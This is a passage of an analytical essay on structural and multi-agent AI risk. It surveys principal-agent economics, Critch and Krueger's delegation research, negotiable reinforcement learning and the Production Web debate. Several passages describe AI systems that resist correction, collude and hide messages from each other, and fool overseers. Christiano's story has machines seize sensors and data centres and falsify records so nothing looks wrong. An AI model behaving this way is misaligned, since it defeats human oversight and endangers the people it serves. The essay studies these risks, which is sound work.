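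Economists call part of the cost of delegation an agency rent. Suppose a shop manager would accept the job for £50,000 a year. The owner can't see how hard the manager works, so pays £60,000 to give the manager something to lose if caught idling. The extra £10,000 is the agency rent. If the manager idles anyway and sales suffer, the owner gets less out of the arrangement, which Hanson calls an agency failure.

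Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI does twice as much for people, they gain about twice as much and also lose about twice as much to rents and failures. As he understood Christiano, the losses had to grow so much faster than the gains that people ended up ruined, not just worse off. He knew of nothing in the economic literature that supported this. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide information, when results are noisy or when agents can easily coordinate, but not that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are typically modest. Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupider ones.

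Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put this objection to Christiano, who answered that the stories don't require unusually high rents, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich. Humans would become richer too, but they would no longer be the only power in the world. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. On this account, the great loss comes later, when the AI systems use what they have accumulated, which the economics of agency doesn't cover. Similarly, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the enormous harm she causes isn't an agency rent.

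This answers Hanson's objection, but it changes the first story. The original sounded as though life would get worse while the figures improved, and Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had apparently read it the same way. He objected that since the Industrial Revolution people have used more proxies and pursued them harder, while things have kept getting better. That record is good evidence against the story as he and Hanson read it, but weaker evidence against Christiano's clarified version, in which people may go on getting richer while their share of influence shrinks. It is less clear why anyone should mind the clarified version. Carlier and Davidson were not sure, but suggested that resources are finite, so whatever influence AI systems gain, humans lose.

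Christiano's answer also depends on AI systems earning some rents. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that economic theory confirms AI systems will earn them, but changed "will" to "could" after Wei Dai pointed to a model in which the agent earns no rent, even though its interests differ from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. The change matters because the AI systems would get rich through rents. Competition between copies might hold rents down, since anyone with the hardware can copy an AI cheaply, while tasks that are complex and hard to monitor would push rents up. Carlier and Davidson knew of no economist who had worked out which effect would be stronger.

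Carlier and Davidson also found that Hanson's literature was less relevant than its size suggests. Economists' models usually assume that the principal and the agent are both perfectly rational, so the agent is no cleverer than the principal who hires it. After a long search that included asking specialists in contract theory, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that somebody will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought this was enough to defeat Hanson's objection, because institutions might not be able to hold powerful AI systems to any agreement. Carlier and Davidson disagreed, partly because they thought people would soon notice that they couldn't enforce contracts with AI and would stop using it. The weakness of that reply, as the mayor in the police example shows,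 is that people can only stop in time if they can still see that something is wrong.

Hanson had claimed less than this exchange might suggest. His main point was that anyone who thinks AI agents will be radically different from human ones needs to argue for it. The shortage of relevant models doesn't excuse Christiano from making that argument, but it also means Hanson can't draw much reassurance from the literature.

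Hanson also argued that even severe problems with AI agents would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details. This was reasonable in 2019, but it is much less so now that researchers can study such agents directly. In a later comment on Hanson's post, a reader described an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023) in which agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent economics to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own, and argues that economists had already defined several of the behaviours that AI researchers were naming. If so, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's hunch about other disciplines was right here too.

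### Why people might not turn back

If AI systems pursue the wrong proxies, people could presumably see the damage and change course. Clarke spent about 70 hours on this gap in Christiano's first story and described five things that might keep people from doing so.

Competition is the first obstacle to giving up such systems. A police department that gives up cheap predictive software may miss its crime targets, and its chief's career may suffer. Lobbying by people who profit from the systems is a second obstacle. It is also unclear whether anything is wrong, because the systems improve every metric they are trained on, which leaves critics with only a vague feeling that something is. Dependency makes all of this worse. Clarke imagines research showing that electricity would eventually make the future less good. People would look for ways to modify the grid and for flaws in the research,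 but they would hardly give up electricity. Giving up AI might be harder still, because once machines have replaced most doctors and lawyers, the schools that could train human replacements will probably have closed. Finally, the systems may resist. A narrow system might only manage appearances, while a more general one could split its opponents or cut the funding for research into better systems.

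Clarke's best historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without them. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

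Shah found this parallel close to how such a failure would probably happen. It illustrates well how a series of sensible bargains can end in dispossession. But the British were a rival power with their own aims, and nobody had trained them to pursue a crude version of what the Māori wanted. In that respect the parallel fits the second story at least as well as the first, the one Clarke was trying to explain.

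Clarke was less sure how bad the result would be. It could be anything from slow extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls short of what it could have achieved. Christiano guessed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a failure to align AI makes the future roughly 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is an average over many outcomes, so we can't infer from it which of Clarke's worlds to expect. Shulman doubted that an outcome between Clarke's extremes would last. He thought people would use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, or, if they had lost the power to do that, would go on to lose nearly everything.

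### If there were only one developer

We can test how much the first story depends on competition by imagining that a single, cautious developer makes all the world's AI and no rival can overtake it. This developer could test each system for years, deploy few of them and switch any of them off without losing customers. Clarke's first obstacle would be gone, and so would most of the second, because no other firms would be lobbying for weaker rules.

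A lone developer still has to train its systems on something it can measure, and it still can't measure whether they are really helping. Patience gives it more chances to notice a bad proxy, but doesn't give it a good one. If it goes ahead, people may come to depend on systems whose work they can't judge, and the systems may still resist correction. Shah thought dependency and resistance were the main reasons to expect that people couldn't turn back, and that competition was relevant but less important. If he was right, having no competitors removes only the less important reason.

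Christiano seems to agree. In *What failure looks like*, the same basic problems arise inside a single laboratory if AI progresses fast enough. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepted that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each, but said that some risk would remain even if almost every aggravating factor in the talk were removed. In the second story, competition might even help, since Christiano lists it among the things that can keep influence-seeking organisations and systems from taking over.

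In a crowded market, by contrast, a cautious developer can refuse to sell the police system, but the city will buy one from somebody else. This meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because one firm's restraint leaves the danger about the same. Competition plays the same role in Clarke's short summary of the story, in which some people point out that the systems are a bad idea but competitive pressure keeps them in use.

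The structural part of the first story mainly explains why the failure spreads and why nobody stops it. The failure itself is misalignment in many systems at once. The second story has a smaller structural part, society's growing dependence on automation, and the rest is Bostrom's treacherous turn. Christiano's post is therefore weaker evidence that structural risk was neglected than its reputation suggests. Christiano wanted colleagues to picture misalignment differently, and the remedy in both stories is still to solve intent alignment.

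In a footnote, Clarke worried that the first story could happen even if every AI tried to do what its operators wanted, but left that possibility for another time. Critch raised a similar worry with Christiano in 2021, and "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) is mainly about it.

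## What did research on delegation to AI by several people say was missing?

Even if every AI tried to do what its operators wanted, the operators might want incompatible things. Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already worried about human extinction and wanted to know which technical problems to study. They described 29 research directions, including making neural networks easier to inspect and helping a committee agree on a plan, and explained how each might make extinction less likely. They argued that researchers should prepare for a world with many AI systems and many owners before it arrives. They did not rank the directions or predict a catastrophe.

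### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems, giving the number of people first. If a power company asks one AI to balance supply and demand on its grid, the delegation is single/single. If the company uses one AI to forecast demand, another to set prices and a third to schedule repairs, it is single/multi. If several countries jointly run one AI for a shared grid, it is multi/single. If each country's company has its own AIs, which trade electricity across the borders, it is multi/multi.

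A "single" stakeholder can be an institution if its members agree closely enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open how much agreement is enough. If a power company's directors quarrel over prices, the company can change from one stakeholder into several even though the software stays the same.

New problems appear even when one person is in charge of several AIs. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each AI may be dangerous for all of them at once, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor is off sick but not if they all are. A partial shutdown can be worse. Pilots can normally take off safely, but not when the air traffic controllers have stopped work. Critch and Krueger offered no research directions for problems like these and left them to the reader.

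They filed four research directions under multi/multi. The first is to work out how much computing power and other resources a group would need to build dangerously powerful AI, so that outsiders know when to inspect that group. They warn that published limits may work like speed limits, with everyone staying just below them. Another is teaching AI to respect an unwritten social contract. For example, a self-driving car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep a customer, but it must also respect other cars, and all the cars together must not cause traffic jams. A third is preventing people from modifying an AI in ways that make it unsafe for others. The last is finding economic roles in which nobody has a reason to replace a person with a machine. They give the trivial example of a game that pays only players who can prove they are human, and ask whether any nontrivial roles like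 this exist.

Critch and Krueger's own list has twelve research directions under the simplest case, single/single, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and only four under multi/multi. The imbalance arises partly because they list any direction useful to several classes under the simplest one.

### AI that nobody can stop

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Coal power would not meet the second condition, because people could stop burning coal if they agreed to, even though they have failed to agree.

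Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be fatal to people unless its makers take great care, though it need not be. People can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and diets, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI with an arbitrary planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody picks an AI at random. They also admit they can't say how much care would be enough.

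Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-makers, including ones that rival owners built, so the definition doesn't require one dominant machine. They imagine one group releasing a powerful system that lacks one important ability. A second group then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's system finds it and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built the dangerous system by itself.

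A whole economy could also become prepotent. Suppose automated companies take over finance and manufacturing, and later mining and forestry. Once the companies can supply one another with everything they need, people have nothing to trade with them and lose influence over them. The companies' pollution and use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody decided to put them in charge. Critch gave a longer version of this scenario in 2021, which he called the Production Web.

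Critch and Krueger call this economic displacement, one of four hazardous social conditions they describe. The other three are unsafe races between developers, human enfeeblement and poor public discussion of the danger. Enfeeblement means that people who rely on AI for most mental and physical work may lose the ability to manage AI or older dangers such as nuclear weapons. Public discussion may suffer from false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the association with science fiction. All four conditions are risk factors in Dafoe's sense.

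### Would solving the simplest case be enough?

Critch and Krueger mainly argue that a single/single world would not last. Once one person can safely delegate to one powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of control over it. Its creators may also disagree about what to do with it, especially if they never expected to succeed. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It is a claim about incentives, so it doesn't apply if the first owner gains a decisive strategic advantage.

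Technical researchers may not have to do anything about it, since people might manage many AIs through treaties and laws, as they have managed other technologies. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Critch and Krueger point to the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Engineers also agreed on the basic rules of the internet without any formal hierarchy. As counterexamples, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the stock market plunge, and the First World War, when generals had not yet worked out how to fight with machine guns and mustard gas. They also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution and attempts to seize power might speed up too.

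They don't claim to know which side is right, but they recommend preparing anyway, because it would be too late to start once the world had become unstable. I would add that the 14 years in the optimists' best example is quick for a treaty but could be very slow for AI.

Critch and Krueger also thought progress on the simplest case could do harm. Understanding how one person can direct one AI makes the harder cases easier to study, but it can also help companies release products to millions of people before anyone understands how the products will interact. A developer that believes its AI is under control may also be more willing to race. They still called alignment the first and simplest prerequisite, and thought the harder cases were very unlikely to go well without it.

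Critch and Krueger compared five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018 for evidence that researchers had concentrated on one principal. Four did not directly address AI that serves several stakeholders. The exception, a 2015 agenda by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues, touched on the subject in a section on law and ethics. This is decent evidence of a gap in research, though five agendas are a small sample and all come from AI safety. Economists and political scientists had studied voting and bargaining for decades, and Critch and Krueger drew on their work.

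### One robot, two owners

Critch had already published a first result on the multi/single case, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2017), described two players with different beliefs who might cooperate to build a machine that acts for both. So at least one person central to classical AI risk research was working on AI with several principals three years before the complaint about neglect.

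The motive was to prevent a race to build AI. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own as fast as it can. A better way of sharing the AI could remove one reason for them to race.

Both nations would presumably want a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. If they have the same beliefs about the world, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the answer. The AI should maximise the expected value of

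w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ measure how good an outcome is for each principal, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. The weights stay the same whatever happens.

Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals have different beliefs. After observing o, the AI should choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

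P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed, taking the AI's actions as given. E₁[U₁] is how well the first principal would expect the action to serve them after updating their beliefs on the observations. Each principal's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well they predicted events. If both principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and don't affect the choice, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

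For example, suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and an event occurs that the first had given a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.45 and 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale these to 0.9 and 0.1. If the first principal then thinks the next event is 20% likely and the second thinks it is 80% likely, and it happens, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. A statistician would use the same calculation to decide how much to trust each of two theories, but here it determines how much each principal's wishes count. A principal who gave no chance at all to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

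Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will either divide a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

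The formula produces the same policy. If the cake is red, the weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. With fixed equal weights, splitting would score 20 and giving either person the whole cake would score 15, whatever the colour. With other fixed weights, the robot would either still split the cake or give the same person the whole cake every time, except at two borderline weights where options tie. Critch and Russell show that even then the robot can't give both people an expected 27.

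Bob might understandably feel cheated when the cake turns out to be red. He likes cake as much as he did before, and his only mistake was guessing the wrong colour. The bet also gives the two of them a total of only 30, whoever wins, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40. Each expected 27 only because each expected to win, and they couldn't both be right. "Pareto-optimal" in this theorem means optimal by each person's own beliefs at the start, so a Pareto-optimal deal can still be unfair.

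Alice can reply that Bob knew all this and agreed. That reply seems good enough when they are sharing a cake, but it is less convincing when nations are sharing control over a powerful AI, because a nation that had just lost nearly all its influence would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell concede that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They also assume that the principals leave the AI alone once it is running and that they know each other's beliefs, though in practice a nation might lie about what it expects.

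Critch and Krueger later proposed, among other directions, giving each stakeholder control over part of a shared AI, perhaps including the power to stop it. This might reassure a nervous partner, but it would also let Bob switch off the robot as soon as he saw a red cake. A veto protects people from an unfair result by making it harder to commit to the bet, so I don't see how to get the full benefit of both the veto and the bet.

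Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the idea at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They built a simple agent that follows the rule and examined its behaviour in a simple environment. The experiment was much simpler than a treaty, but the paper brought the several-owners problem to mainstream AI researchers before 2019.

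### Critch's marks out of ten

Five months after the report with Krueger, Critch made a stronger claim in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), arguing that alignment research was not enough to prevent extinction and that contributing to it generally did not help do so, except as a way for researchers to learn. The post scored ten research areas on usefulness and neglect, using scores Critch called "entirely subjective". A high neglect score means that technical progress falls far short of what Critch thought the world needed, even if the subject is fashionable.

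| Research area | What it studies | Usefulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teaching AI what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable when conditions change | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AIs to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 |
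| Side-effect minimisation | Preventing damage such as the broken vase | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Making AI decisions fair | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding people and firms responsible for AI | 8 | 8 | 7 |

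Critch's scores only partly support the claim that researchers had neglected problems involving several people. Critch classed fairness, social choice and accountability as areas involving several people and gave them an average neglect score of 5 for 2020, compared with 4 for the four single/single areas. The most neglected area, agent foundations, does not require a human. Preference learning stands out because it was central to alignment research at the time, yet Critch thought it was hardly neglected and hardly useful.

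Critch's reason was that companies already wanted AI that understands their customers, so progress would come anyway. More research would bring products out sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Critch compared the situation to 2011, when deep learning had seemed likely to take off and create an urgent need for alignment research. Now alignment itself seemed about to take off and create a need for something further. The forecast was right about preference learning, which companies soon used to train chatbots, but it is harder to tell whether that made the world less safe.

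According to Critch, the more useful research areas help people prepare for what the public will demand of AI companies. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but not as easily if researchers have already published one. Interpretability could help rival institutions check one another's systems. Social choice theory might help people write rules for a society in which algorithms act too quickly for humans to supervise.

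Christiano disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He thought that helping developers control what their AI is trying to do would directly reduce the risk, because the AI would be less likely to do things that nobody wants. Critch also assumed that a firm releases its product once it reaches a required level of reliability, such as 99%, so better research on robustness mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought firms weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, so better research would also make the released product somewhat more reliable.

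Christiano also doubted that sharing AI needed much new technical work. Firms and governments could use aligned AI through their existing procedures, and AIs representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society healthier and may hasten its destruction. An AI also has to fit into society, which means people other than its owner must be able to see that it is useful and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it does.

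Rohin Shah objected that public demands such as "make it fair" are vague, and engineers have to turn them into something they can train an AI to do. That work is very close to preference learning, which Critch had rated one out of ten. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, had worked for a medical equipment company. Regulators in that industry demand a long paper trail and can keep a product off the market, and he argued that governments could treat powerful AI the same way without any new computer science. Daniel Filan worried that Critch trusted public demands too much, since established firms often capture their regulators and use the rules against new competitors.

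Holtman's objection seems to me the most damaging to the programme, though not to the worry behind it. If audits and licences would be enough, then what is missing is political will. Shah's objection shows that the two kinds of research are harder to separate than the marks suggest.

Shah and Critch's underlying disagreement was about probabilities. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent one, and was much more optimistic than Critch about how well society would govern AI. Critch thought the largest share of the risk came from problems other than an AI at odds with its user or creator, and adopted Dafoe's term "structural risk" for them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed that aligning AI with society was a separate problem, but wanted to know more before making it the priority. Researchers should move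 on to it if someone will solve single-user alignment in time anyway, but wait if solving that first would make the social problem easy, so someone could accept every idea in Critch's post and still choose to work on alignment.

### From sharing a robot to policing a crowd

Later mathematical work addressed the problem of lying. An assistance game is a model in which a robot acts for a person but is at first unsure what the person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a robot that serves many people with different wishes, each of whom may have a reason to mislead it. If the robot tries to maximise everyone's total satisfaction, people can get more of what they want by exaggerating how much they care about it.

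Fickinger and colleagues studied a version in which people first make choices for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts for the whole group. To mislead the robot, a person has to make choices they like less. For example, a household robot might watch everyone cook for a week before it takes over the kitchen. Someone who likes curry, but wants the robot to think they like it far more than anything else, has to eat curry all week. That might not deter them if the robot will then cook for ten years.

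A December sequel by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) addressed Gibbard's theorem from voting theory. Roughly, the theorem implies that any voting method with three or more possible outcomes and no element of chance either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards tactical voting. The sequel avoids this problem in a setting where people first do some work that benefits them and reveals their preferences, and a robot then acts to increase their total benefit. Honesty is then everyone's best strategy, even though no one has all the power and more than two outcomes are possible.

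Also in December 2020, Dafoe and several colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which was broader than the work on shared robots. They wanted AI researchers to study cooperation among people, among machines, and between people and machines, including how agents understand one another, communicate, make credible promises and build institutions.

But cooperation between machines is not always good for people. Critch had given multi-agent reinforcement learning two out of ten partly because fleets of AIs that work well together might exclude humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this danger as collusion, alongside miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, and conflict, in which their goals clash. It also describes seven factors that make such failures more likely,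 including network effects, selection pressures and the difficulty of trusting another agent's commitments.

Hammond and colleagues still complained that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems, though they acknowledged exceptions, including a 2006 paper on failures that emerge only when several agents interact. They noted that a 2023 survey has a category for AI races but mostly considers competition between firms or states. Structural and multi-agent risks were therefore not neglected equally. By 2023 the standard lists of risks included races, while interactions between the AIs themselves still got less attention.

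Research on those interactions has since become more practical. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for collusion, cites the 2025 report and work on language models that divide up markets and agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text. These are the kind of multi/multi problems Critch and Krueger had in mind, and researchers can now test them on real systems.

Economists were studying a version of the multi/multi problem 38 years before Critch and Krueger gave it that name. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026), which concerns several principals who each direct an agent of their own, discusses a theorem that the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1982. The paper first gives an example in which two principals never reach a stable set of choices. Each can either act on a report from an agent or ignore it and always choose option C. If the second principal ignores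 the report, the first does best by acting on it, and the second then does best by acting on it too. But once the second does so, the first is better off always choosing C, the second then does the same, and the cycle begins again. This happens even though the principals use only arrangements that give the agents no reason to lie. Myerson's theorem shows that a weaker kind of equilibrium must exist in such problems if the options are finite.

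## Can AI systems each serve their owners and still bring disaster together?

Myerson's theorem deals with principals who might otherwise never reach a stable set of choices. Principals can also reach a stable set that they all regret, even if every AI is honest and obedient. If this could happen on a scale that threatens humanity, aligning each AI with its owner would leave this problem unsolved, and the charge that researchers neglected it would be much more serious.

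### The Production Web

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021 to show how AI systems that each serve their owners might still bring disaster together. Its main story begins when several technology companies sell software that can plan, negotiate and analyse a firm's finances. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

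The most automated firms complete deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form the Production Web, the kind of self-sufficient network that Critch and Krueger sketched in 2020. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

For a while people do very well. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to sue the companies, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers are better off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people can't live without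 them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries give way. A fast version starts with automated organisations that broker deals for a fee. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Then three of them divide up the Earth and cover it with factories that build more factories.

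Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept and comments on the forum as tkgilbert, explained that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, accounts for these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms.

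In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding companies that produce faster, so shutting down one company mostly makes room for another. Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad, and would like to see some that protect people.

The idea also applies to war. In a shorter story, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if its sensors detect an attack. One country's system malfunctions and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether a computer launches the weapons or a human officer under standing orders does. Critch accepts that this is also an accident and that more reliable sensors would help, but he adds that a relationship that didn't depend on threats would help too.

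Critch's complaint about neglect was that few people thought technically about both existential risk from AI and these collective processes. Social scientists had done much of the work on the processes, and Critch also listed earlier examples from AI safety. In this report's terms, Critch describes a gap in research but doesn't claim a gap in ideas.

### What has to be true

The Production Web stories don't come with a formal argument, but they need roughly these six claims:

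1. Companies that hand decisions to AI work faster and more cheaply than companies that keep people involved.
2. Competition shrinks or replaces any company that refuses to do so.
3. Automated companies do best by trading with each other, until they need neither human workers nor human customers.
4. Governments fail to stop them, because they can't follow what is happening or are afraid of losing business to other countries.
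5. A self-sufficient network of companies has no commercial reason to preserve things that only people need, so it uses them up.
6. At every step, each AI does what its owner wants, or at least what its owner allows.

The first two claims are the most ordinary, but they may be too strong. One reviewer, who had asked every researcher they mentored to study the post, still doubted that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. If the reviewer is right, the disaster would arrive more slowly, giving governments more time to act.

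The sixth claim is the important one here because, without it, the Production Web would be a story about many misaligned machines, and the remedy would be the alignment research people were already doing.

### Would a loyal machine let this happen?

Kosoy and Christiano replied in the comments that the machines in the story were misaligned in the usual sense. Critch had described the companies as loosely maximising production. Christiano asked why any company would do that if its AI were working for the shareholders, who want money they can spend and a world to spend it in. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading and ask for its help in avoiding it. If oxygen were running out, an aligned machine would try as hard to secure oxygen as to supply the factories with electricity.

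Critch answered with a story in which a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to run the company without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between the boards, and antitrust law may make it harder to fix.

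Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a tiny imperfection could have an enormous effect over many decisions. This reasoning applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them, and part of a loyal assistant's job is to correct them. Critch, however, doubted that nearly aligned systems would reliably correct themselves.

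Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of misalignment but thought the machine in Critch's answer was plainly misaligned, because it keeps the board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Alignment research tries to prevent that kind of drift. Another reader suggested that the disagreement might depend on how difficult the meetings are. The machine starts out only slightly misaligned if a small team can check it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if checking it takes a large fraction of the work that went into training it.

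They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was so small that companies willing to ignore human welfare would gain influence very slowly. He gave the example of an investor who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%. In his example, the investor's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by closer to a third, which supports Christiano's case.

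Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny but expected ruthless organisations to gain an advantage early on, as others copied or invested in them. He also thought their shared, simple aims would make it easier for them to cooperate. Christiano asked for a concrete case, and questioned why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their countries do. He argued that a manufacturer that gave away its methods would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that competition would favour the fast, simple parts of each company, which are less tied to human interests. That may be right, but it describes companies becoming misaligned from within, so it supports most of Christiano's argument.

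Shulman thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion economy, and China produced more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Loyal advisers would tell their leaders that they would otherwise die along with everyone else. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which leaders have managed so far, and thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its owner would remove most of the risk. In Critch's personal judgment, there was still a 10% or greater chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single power.

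Another comment gave what may be a better example than the Production Web. In it, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend making automatic threats, the leaders agree, and the threats lead to a war that nobody can stop in time. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this danger. Perhaps it would, but a loyal system isn't necessarily competent, and leaders may not discover its incompetence until a crisis.

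### A story that both of them could accept

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he said was similar to Critch's in many ways. In the story, machines run factories, design weapons and invest people's savings. People soon understand too little to judge the work itself, so they judge the results. In some early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages home still look cheerful.

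People respond sensibly by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising machines for frauds that come to light months later. This works for years, but machines also build the new cameras, and all the machines are trying to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually they seize the sensors and data centres and replace the records with ones that will always show good news, by which time people are dead or powerless.

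Competition matters here much as it does in Critch's story. The factories mainly make parts for other factories. People could still shut everything down, but the United States won't do so unless China does too. Christiano nevertheless said in the comments that every machine in the story was misaligned. Each was trying to produce something that people would later judge to be good, rather than trying to do what people wanted and failing because of how the machines interacted.

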